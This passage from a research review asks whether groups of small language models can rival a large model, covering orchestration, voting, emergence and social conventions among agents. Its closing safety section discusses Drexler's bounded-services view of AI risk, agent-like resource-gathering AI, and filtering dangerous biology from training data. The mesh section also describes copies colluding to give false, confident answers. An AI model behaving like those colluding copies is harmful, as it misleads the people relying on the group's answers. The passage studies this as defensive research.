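It's also unclear whether the group beats its best member, Qwen 3.5 9B. The group's error was 5.8% lower, but it won only 13 of 20 competitions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). It also wrote five times as many programs and cost 3.5 times as much. In the group's favour, it reached Qwen's final result after spending, on average, 63% of Qwen's budget. But Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test what Qwen could do with the rest of the money. For $1.42, Qwen could have written about 800 programs, though it might have gained little, since it had already gone long stretches without improving.

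Running the five models separately and keeping the best result would have cost $1.68 per competition. The group did 6.1% better than the best separate run, but the difference wasn't significant either. Nananukul and Kejriwal used only one random seed, so a repeat could change any of these narrow results.

The comparison with the 122-billion-parameter model depends on whether one counts compute or memory. The large model is a mixture of experts with about 10 billion active parameters, so it needs about as much arithmetic per token as one member of the group. By that measure the group used several times as much compute, although its models need far less memory. In two competitions, no small model could write a working starting program in 30 tries, so Qwen 3.5 122B supplied one. The group won medals in 18% of the competitions, far behind the best agents, which use frontier models for 12 to 24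 hours and win medals in up to 80%.

A second task, speeding up code on a simulated processor, gives better evidence that working together helps. When told only whether its code was correct, the group cut the running time by 11.1%. The five models working alone achieved almost nothing, though in total they wrote as many programs at almost the same cost. Qwen 3.5 122B cut the time by 30.5% for slightly more money. When also told which check failed first, the group cut the time by 8.3% and Qwen 3.5 122B made no progress. Such a large swing suggests that single runs on this task aren't very reliable.

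### A trained mesh of very small models

DiVE uses ordinary models and has a program do the checking. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) instead trains models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters to judge their own answers and help one another. Each copy of a model attempts the problem, and an added component estimates the chance that its answer is right. The most confident copy sends the others a short hint. Copies with low confidence try again and keep the new answer only if it gets a higher confidence score. A vote weighted by confidence then decides the final answer. In training, a revision earns +1 if it corrects a wrong answer and −1 if it replaces a right one with a wrong one, and a hint earns the average reward of the revisions it led to.

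For each of three models, a mesh of three copies did at least as well as an ordinary vote among 32 copies, while writing at most six texts. With 32 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, the mesh solved 72.2% of a set of MATH-500 problems, compared with 49.2% for the ordinary vote. A confidence-weighted vote without hints reached 59.0%, so both the trained judge and the hints helped.

On GSM8K, Turkcan compared three sizes from one model family. The table gives scores in percent.

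| Model | Vote, 3 copies | Vote, 32 copies | Mesh, 3 copies | Mesh, 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 42.9 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 70.5 |
| 2 billion | 43.2 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 85.5 |
| 4 billion | 57.9 | 64.5 | 72.6 | 86.5 |

Three trained copies of the smallest model scored about as well as an ordinary vote among three copies of a model five times the size. But the larger model improves with the same training, and is then more efficient. Three copies of the 2-billion-parameter model matched 32 copies of the smallest with less than half the compute. Turkcan did not compare these groups with a large model. All the scores are low for GSM8K, probably because the models had to answer in at most 320 tokens. A single copy of the base version of Limite 1B solved 81% of the problems.

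The mesh needs problems with known answers for training, so it suits tasks where small models already do well. It also needs protection against bad members. In an attack where four of eight copies gave the same false answer with stated certainty, an ordinary vote got every problem wrong. With the smallest model, a mesh that checked each answer with its own judge still solved 50.7% of problems, down from 66.7% without the attack.

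Hints helped in mathematics because one copy had found a step the others missed. Turkcan found the same pattern in a traffic simulation, where messages cut delays in severe jams because only one junction could detect each blockage. In two other simulated tasks, where every agent could see what it needed, messages made no measurable difference.

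## When does dividing work among agents help, and when does it hurt?

Developers can divide a problem among agents so that no agent has to read or do everything, whereas pooling gives every model the whole problem. Dividing works well when the parts are independent, such as looking up the revenues of forty companies, and badly when each step depends on the one before. Small models also seem to be poor at dividing up work unless developers train them for it.

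### What an orchestrator does

Usually one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task and hands out the parts. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system for answering hard questions by searching the web. The orchestrator writes a brief for each part, with a limited goal, the relevant evidence so far and any conditions still to meet. A subagent, here another copy of the same model, searches and sends back a short report with its findings, sources and any remaining uncertainty. The orchestrator reads the reports, asks for more work if necessary and writes the final answer. It never reads the web pages themselves, so its context stays short.

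Subagents can also work at the same time, but the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest. Suppose the orchestrator takes 10 steps and its three subagents take 5, 10 and 25. One agent doing all the work would need 50 steps. The group needs 10 + 25 = 35, so the group is only about 1.4 times as fast. By this count, the systems Wu and colleagues measured were 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

Dividing a task also adds work. A subagent's report leaves out most of what the subagent learned, so its reader may have to work some of that out again. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the work that a single agent and a group would do on a task with three strictly ordered steps. Both have to complete the steps, but the group also has to write and read a message at each handoff and fill in its gaps. Unless one of the agents can see or do something that the others can't, dividing the task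 adds this work and gains nothing.

Subagents may duplicate each other's work because they don't know what the others are doing. They also pass on their errors. In an example from the same paper, three subagents each make a mistake 10% of the time, and the result is right only if all three parts are, so it is wrong 27.1% of the time. If a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 14.3%.

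This overhead tends to grow with the size of the group. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and 32 agents can form 496. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. But total tokens increased throughout, and token counts don't measure the quality of the software, so eight isn't necessarily the best number.

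### How errors build up

If a task has s steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of success is p^s. With a 99% success rate per step, an agent completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. It would need a 99.93% success rate per step to have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps.

Small differences between models therefore matter much more on long tasks. On a single step, a model that is right 98% of the time is almost as good as one that is right 99% of the time, but it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 13% of the time. The formula underestimates success when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes, as a programmer does when a test fails. Dividing the work could help here because each handoff is a natural place to check for mistakes, but a handoff without a check only adds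 a chance to lose information.

### The same models alone and in groups

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when groups beat single agents, and later expanded the study. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without checking them
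- an orchestrator with subagents
- a group of equals that debate until they agree
- an orchestrator whose subagents can also message one another

The study used six benchmarks, but Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks were run, which left 260 configurations. Prompts, tools and the reasoning budget were the same in every arrangement. The table gives the average score for single agents, in percent, and the relative change in that score for two kinds of group.

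| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

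Groups of equals gained 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks. Across all the groups and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%.

Judging from the agents' logs, the results probably differ so much because only the financial task had enough separate work for several agents. One subagent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third could look at its operations, while a single agent searched one source after another and covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third did useful work, because the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory.

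Even the equal budgets may have favoured the groups. Single agents and groups with an orchestrator had nearly the same overall success rate, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, presumably because messages between agents were not counted in the reasoning budget.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator to check the work. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the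 arrangements, error amplification had no clear effect on scores.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scores above about 45%, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes just as much effort. This rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on the two benchmarks they added later. But groups of equals did better than single agents that scored 63% on office tasks, and groups with an orchestrator did worse than single agents that scored 34% on command-line work. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust result, but the statistical term that produces it doesn't hold up in their strictest test. That test supports only the finding that groups score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher.

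The formula fitted to all 260 configurations explains 37% of the variation in held-out scores. A much simpler one, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so measuring coordination in detail adds very little to the prediction of scores. The full formula is better at choosing an arrangement. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the fit was much harder.

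All nine models are commercial, and even the weakest, such as GPT-5 nano, are fairly capable. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about models with a few billion parameters. A very small model working alone will score below 45% more often, which leaves a group more room to improve, but the model may also write worse briefs and reports.

### A million steps without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A single model usually fails with more than five or six disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER and GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

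MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new positions, which go into the next prompt. For each move, the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. It throws out answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model makes far more mistakes in long answers.

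If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the system has a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. If each vote is right only 99% of the time, that chance falls to about 34%, but requiring a four-vote lead raises it to 99%. Meyerson and colleagues show that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger one.

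The researchers also estimated the cost with other models. The small model GPT-OSS-20B would have been the cheapest, but they chose GPT-4.1 mini, only because OpenAI's service was more reliable. More advanced reasoning models weren't worth their higher price. So for a task like this, small models with voting can do what no single model had managed.

Few tasks are like this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues already knew how to break it into steps, and they put the strategy in every prompt. The next call requires only the positions of the disks, so no necessary information is lost in a handoff. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle easily, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, not make one. Someone looking for the cause of a software fault doesn't know the steps in advance, and may not be able to fit what they learned from the last step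 into a short message. Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting agents decide how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, but they describe the results only as promising.

Voting on each step can fail even when the strategy is known. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces on a line swap places. Most moves were easy for the models, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so voting usually picked the wrong move. Each call sees only the current position, so later calls couldn't correct the mistake. Voting became unreliable for o4-mini with more than 11 pieces on each side, even though the puzzle takes only 195 moves with 13.

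Pushkin and Abbé improved on this by giving the model slightly more context. When the votes disagree, their system has the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then compares the plans at the disputed move. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. The moves that were hard also differed between models, so a mixed group might get some of them right.

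### Training agents to coordinate

Most of these systems use models not trained specifically to divide work. Wu and colleagues tested how much such training helps, using Ling-3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% when it could hand out work to a swarm of copies. After training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with the swarm. Training therefore made the model better at searching as well as at coordinating, and the swarm added only seven points to the trained model's score.

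Deciding which subagents to reward is hard in this kind of training because a group can find the right answer despite a misleading report, or fail despite a good one. Wu and colleagues therefore had a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Training never penalised a helpful report for the group's failure or rewarded a harmful one for the group's success.

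However, the table of training stages shows that this reinforcement learning added little accuracy. The swarm already scored 72.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the new method raised that by one point. Two simpler kinds of reinforcement learning lowered it. The main benefit was speed, because the longest chain of steps that had to happen in order became 39.5% shorter.

Three larger models, with 284 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 6 to 9 points higher on the same questions when they could delegate to a swarm, even without this training. Their developers may have trained them to delegate, but the results fit the idea that larger models delegate more easily.

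Very small models can also learn to divide work among agents. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to act as both orchestrator and subagents. They tested it on WideSearch, where the task is to fill in a large table with facts from the web. Results are scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries it found.

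| System | Score for single entries | Score for whole rows |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one agent | 20.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, group | 31.2 | 8.4 |
| 4B model trained to work alone | 28.1 | 6.5 |
| 4B model trained to work in a group | 40.0 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion), one agent | 41.3 | 20.7 |

On single entries, the trained group came very close to DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 170 times the size of each member. It was further behind on whole rows, and each system completed only 0.4% of the tables correctly. DeepSeek-R1 was a year old by then and worked alone, so the comparison favours the small group.

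Here even the untrained group did much better than one agent, unlike Ling-3-Flash's swarm. This is probably because a table can be split into separate searches, while a BrowseComp question has one answer, and each search usually depends on what the last one found.

### Does a group of small models need a large leader?

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly by changing the orchestrator while keeping the same pool of cheaper models as subagents. The benchmark has 400 problems of eight kinds, including finding the cause of a software failure, reviewing a scientific paper and writing a long survey. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer the problem itself, so it has to delegate to the subagents.

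A group with a poor orchestrator can do worse than one of its own members. With GPT-5.4 as orchestrator, the group's average score was 50.5. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, it was 25.2, barely above the 24.4 that GPT-5 mini, the best model in the pool, scored alone. That small lead came entirely from mathematics. On the other seven kinds of problem, the group with the small orchestrator averaged 18.9, while GPT-5 mini alone averaged 25.0.

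On four kinds of problem, the group led by GPT-5.4 clearly beat both repeated attempts by GPT-5 mini and a vote among the models in the pool, so extra attempts don't explain its success. But Gao and colleagues don't compare the group with GPT-5.4 working alone, so we can't tell whether someone with access to that model would do better by using the group.

Orchestrators were generally worst at merging the subagents' results, according to a model that judged their work, and the weaker ones had particular trouble with it. But some of what a good orchestrator does can be written down. Gao and colleagues had a model summarise GPT-5.4's earlier runs as advice on how to divide each kind of task and which subagents to use. They gave this advice to four other orchestrators, not including Qwen3-30B-A3B, and scores rose in 14 of 16 cases.

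Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On web research, groups with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with weak subagents and a strong orchestrator, in all three model families. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues' weak orchestrators, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, were still much more capable than a typical small model and had only one kind of task to divide.

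A small model can also learn to direct larger ones. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator to choose among tools and other models, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost and following the user's preferences. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. Without such training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model sent most of the work to GPT-5, the strongest model available, regardless of cost. GPT-5 was also a poor orchestrator because it relied too much on GPT-5 mini. The trained orchestrator could still call GPT-5 for the hard parts, so its score doesn't show what a group of small models could do alone. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini directed groups clearly better than a 7-billion-parameter model untrained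 for the job.

So a group of small models doesn't need a large leader if its developers know what kind of task it will face. If they know the exact steps, as in MAKER, an ordinary program can assign them. A small model can learn to lead when developers know only the kind of task, though so far larger models have helped with the training. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the practice tasks for WideSeek-R1, and GPT-5 judged the answers for ToolOrchestra. A large leader seems to be much better for varied and unfamiliar work, but it's worth checking first whether that model would do the whole job better alone.

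## Do groups of small models show abilities their members lack?

Groups with a good orchestrator or a reliable verifier sometimes do things that no member did alone, and researchers often call such results "emergent". If small models gained new abilities by interacting, groups of them might match a large model even on tasks where each member is weak. There is good evidence that groups behave in new ways, but much less evidence that they gain new abilities.

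### Emergence in one model and in a group

Research on language models usually ties emergence to size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In their examples, GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers only once they had about 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and only PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better. Wei and colleagues add that these sizes aren't fixed, and that better training data could let smaller models gain an ability.

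Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) reply in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jump can come from the researcher's choice of measure. Suppose a model writes a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Counting only perfect answers therefore shows a jump where counting correct digits would show steady progress.

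Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility, but they pointed out that jumps also appear in classification tasks, where a model only picks an option. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that smooth measures can also mislead, because a model's probability score can improve without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones.

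That dispute is about models of different sizes. For a group, the relevant comparison is between its members working separately and working together.

### Why a higher score is not enough

A group can outperform all its members without any emergence. A vote among models with independent errors can be more accurate than any of them, but that gain is predictable from their individual accuracy. MAKER's success on its million-step puzzle was predictable in the same way. Other groups improve by keeping whichever attempt passes a check. Beating the average member is even weaker evidence of emergence, since the best member does that alone.

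A test for emergence therefore has to find something in the group that can't be traced to its members individually. Information theory offers a way to do this. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and Y is whether the coins landed differently (the exclusive-or of the two results). Knowing one result gives 0 bits of information about Y, while knowing both gives 1 bit, which is enough to determine it. Information available only from the parts jointly is called synergy.

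If both people instead watch the same coin toss, and Y is the result, each has the whole bit, so their information about Y is redundant. If they toss separate coins and Y is the result of one of them, the person who tossed that coin has unique information about Y.

Partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about Y into redundancy R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergy S:

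I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

There are three equations and four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a rule for one of the terms. A common choice is to set R equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). The number of terms grows so quickly with the number of sources that the full calculation is impractical for six or more. Researchers therefore usually analyse pairs or triplets.

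### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used such measures to study groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the group's size or one another's guesses. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

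The game is hard because similar agents change their guesses in the same way. If the target is 87 and all ten agents guess 8, the total of 80 is too low. If they all switch to 9, the total of 90 is too high. To win, seven have to guess 9 while the other three stay at 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The perspective-taking prompt included a persona and also asked each agent to consider what others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

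To look for synergy, Riedl measured how well two agents' current guesses together predicted their next guesses, beyond what either guess predicted alone. A separate test of the whole group compared how well the group's current error predicted its next error with the sum of what the individual guesses predicted. Riedl checked both scores against scrambled versions of the data to rule out patterns that would appear without coordination.

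Taken together, the groups scored higher than the scrambled data on both tests. The evidence from individual groups was weaker. About 32% showed significant synergy on the pair test, but only 3.5% did on the whole-group test, less than the 5% expected by chance.

The prompts changed how the agents coordinated. With the plain prompt, the differences between agents came mostly from random drift. Personas gave them lasting habits, so some regularly guessed higher than others. Sets of three agents reliably predicted where the group's error was heading only with the perspective-taking prompt. Even then, three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, so the agents seem to have coordinated mainly by aligning with the group rather than through more complex combinations of roles.

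This coordination didn't make the GPT-4.1 groups win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better. The evidence for synergy also depends on how the data are processed. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bands instead of two and applied one correction for trends, synergy between pairs appeared with the plain and persona prompts but not with the perspective-taking prompt. With a stricter correction, it appeared only with the perspective-taking prompt.

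Riedl then repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of groups that won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Qwen3 235B (22 billion active) | 51 | 71 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (size undisclosed) | 60 | 75 | 71 |

The one small model did far worse than the rest. Most of its groups kept swinging between too high and too low. Its agents differed from one another in 80% to 92% of groups, depending on the prompt, but they didn't use those differences to complement each other. Tests for synergy gave mixed results. Its groups did worst when told to think about the other agents, although the difference from the plain prompt could be due to chance. Riedl attributes the small model's failure to its weaker ability to reason about what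 others are thinking.

Thinking about others could also hurt a much larger model's performance. Qwen3's agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the rest of the group might be doing. Riedl reduced the problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

This evidence is limited to one game and one small model, but it suggests that agents have to be fairly capable before they can coordinate at all. That makes it less likely that interaction will make up for weak members.

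### Does synergy mean a new ability?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They say researchers currently use "synergy" to mean several different things, so claims about it can't be compared or properly disputed. Their proposal also implies that perfectly synchronised copies in a swarm can supply only redundant information, so copies of one model need different roles or contexts to complement each other.

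The theory doesn't specify what counts as a part. Riedl and Rosas describe experiments in which the parts were attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different tokens. Synergy was concentrated in the model's middle layers, and removing the synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing the redundant ones. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, considers even smaller parts, artificial neurons, and argues that the ability to recognise cats belongs to the whole network rather than to any one of them. On either view, a single large model is already a system whose parts do more together than separately.

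Synergy is a sensible minimum requirement for claims about groups, but ordinary pooling can meet it. For example, two voters might answer a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, each being right 70% of the time with independent errors. Each vote carries 0.119 bits of information about the answer, and the two together carry 0.219. Under the common rule, redundancy is 0.119 bits and synergy is 0.100, even though the voters never interacted. A calculation like Riedl's whole-group test, which subtracts the information each part provides separately, gives −0.019, so the voters would fail that test despite passing the first.

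Riedl checked the main results with the common rule, calling it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But in the equations above, a larger redundancy (R) means a larger synergy (S), so the rule makes synergy easier to find.

Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when an AI system draws out knowledge that a person had but hadn't expressed. By the same reasoning, a hint that helps one copy of a model solve a problem would count, even if that copy could have solved it alone with more attempts.

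Even clear synergy may not amount to a new ability. In the coin example, anyone who sees both coins can tell whether they differ. A single agent that controlled the whole total in Riedl's game could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The game is hard only because Riedl divided it among agents who can't see one another. Riedl says the study wasn't meant to show that a team outperforms an agent working alone. To show that a group has a new ability, researchers would need to compare it with a single agent that has the same information, tools and total compute.

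### Shared conventions and tipping points

The clearest evidence of emergence in groups is about behavior. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) studies how 24 copies of a model come to agree on a name. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy sees only its own last five meetings, and its prompt describes a game with one other player, without mentioning a wider group.

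The groups settled on a single letter even though nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. For three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then offered only two letters, Q and M. Single agents with no history chose each about half the time. Llama 3.1, for example, picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The researchers also tested how many committed agents, which always give the other letter, are needed to overturn an established convention. The last two columns of the table give that number as a share of the group.

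| Model | Groups that settled on M | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 0% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups that initially agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed to cause a switch. Among Llama 3 agents, one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough to overturn Q, but those agents remembered only three meetings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Claude's result of 26 out of 40 could easily be due to chance.

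The Llama models in this study have 70 billion parameters, too many for most consumer devices. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) included two smaller models, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and QwQ-32B, alongside Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. For every history an agent could have, the researchers extracted the probability that the model would choose each of two words, then used these probabilities to simulate groups.

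Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". Groups of Phi-4 agents mostly behaved as a simple theory of agents with fixed preferences predicts, but differed strongly from it for five of the eleven word pairs.

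Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related pattern in how agents adopt one another's opinions. With Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less.

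### Are the models just repeating what they learned?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions emerged. They argue that a rule in the simulation narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes agreement almost automatic. They also suggest that the models recognise the game from research papers in their training data. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating the same move after a match as the best strategy. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

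In their reply, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that models asked about the game assumed it had only two players. If agents kept using the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. They add that knowing the usual strategy wouldn't explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon one by themselves.

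The reply is convincing about the biases and tipping points, but it does less to show that agreement itself is surprising, because agents that are rewarded for matching their partners and adapt to them have an obvious reason to converge.

The original study's own data suggest a different objection, that the members were already biased. A Llama 3.1 agent that played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its next partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. So the agents, though unbiased on their first move, were biased in how they responded to experience. Testing a single agent with enough different histories would have revealed this bias. Flint and colleagues in effect did this, since they could simulate whole groups from one agent's responses to 1,365 possible histories.

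The group's behaviour is still emergent in the sense that adding up the agents' first choices wouldn't predict it, and a developer who tested one agent with an empty history would miss it. But the interaction amplified a tendency that every member shared, which is probably easier when all the members are copies of one model, as they were in both studies. Models also favoured different words. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Neither study tested groups that mixed different models.

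### From new conduct to new abilities

Agreeing on a letter is a property of a group, but it doesn't help with tasks such as diagnosing an illness or repairing a program. The best evidence that small models gain abilities by interacting comes from experiments that separate the effect of communication from that of extra attempts. In DiVE, five models working together sped up code that they could barely improve separately. Turkcan's mesh solved more mathematics problems with hints than with voting alone.

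These gains could plausibly count as emergence, but they are narrow, and DiVE's gain comes from a single run. Neither study shows that a group that learned to cooperate on one kind of task can then do unrelated work that its members can't.

The evidence mostly suggests that groups of models don't gain general ability that their members lack. Kim and colleagues' groups did no better on average than single agents, even with fairly capable commercial models. No experiment seems to have found a group of small models that came close to a large model's breadth when its members did not.

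A convincing demonstration would compare the group with its best member on several unrelated tasks, giving both the same compute, information and ways to check answers. It would also replace the agents' messages with those from other groups, much as Riedl scrambled the guesses, to see whether the gain disappears. Without such a test, extra attempts, better checking and a sensible division of work are simpler explanations for most of what groups of small models achieve.

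## Would many small models be safer than one large one?

Small models still perform worse than frontier models on most broad tasks, and a less capable model can usually do less harm. This safety advantage would shrink as small models caught up. Other arguments concern how developers divide abilities among models and how the models interact, so they would still apply if a collection of small models could do everything one large model can.

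### Bounded services instead of one agent

Much early work on AI risk imagined a single agent that plans far ahead and gathers resources to reach its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes another route to general ability, called "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or proposing a design, and then stops. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Together they could do any intellectual task without any single agent pursuing its own goals.

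Drexler gives several reasons why such a collection need not act like one agent. Training a model for one task under tight resource limits tends to remove abilities the task doesn't need. Services can also have opposing jobs, such as one proposing a plan and another looking for faults in it. And developers can control what information passes between services even if they don't understand how each one works inside, because a service can't pass on information it never had.

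This argument does not require small models. Drexler's example of a safe service is a translator with very broad knowledge of the world, which it uses only to translate. The argument depends on bounded tasks and controlled connections, and small size helps only by leaving less room for unneeded abilities.

Most of today's specialists don't quite fit the description. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (comprehensive AI services) objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Limite 1B, trained from scratch on mathematics, is close to a service in Drexler's sense. But the small models that Zhou and colleagues trained to select tools began as general Qwen3 models. They probably kept many abilities that selecting tools doesn't require, and anyone who downloads them can use them for something else.

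Drexler also warns that people could use the services to do harm, or to build the kind of agent that the approach is meant to make unnecessary. Interactions between services might also amount to unplanned agent-like behaviour, and Drexler sees no sharp line between agents and other systems.

A group of small models might be easier to inspect than one large model because its members exchange readable text. But there can be far too much text for people to read, and a group of large models exchanges readable text too. Researchers also still struggle to interpret the computations inside a small model.

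### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The obvious way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents about areas of biology that could help people make weapons as well as medicines.

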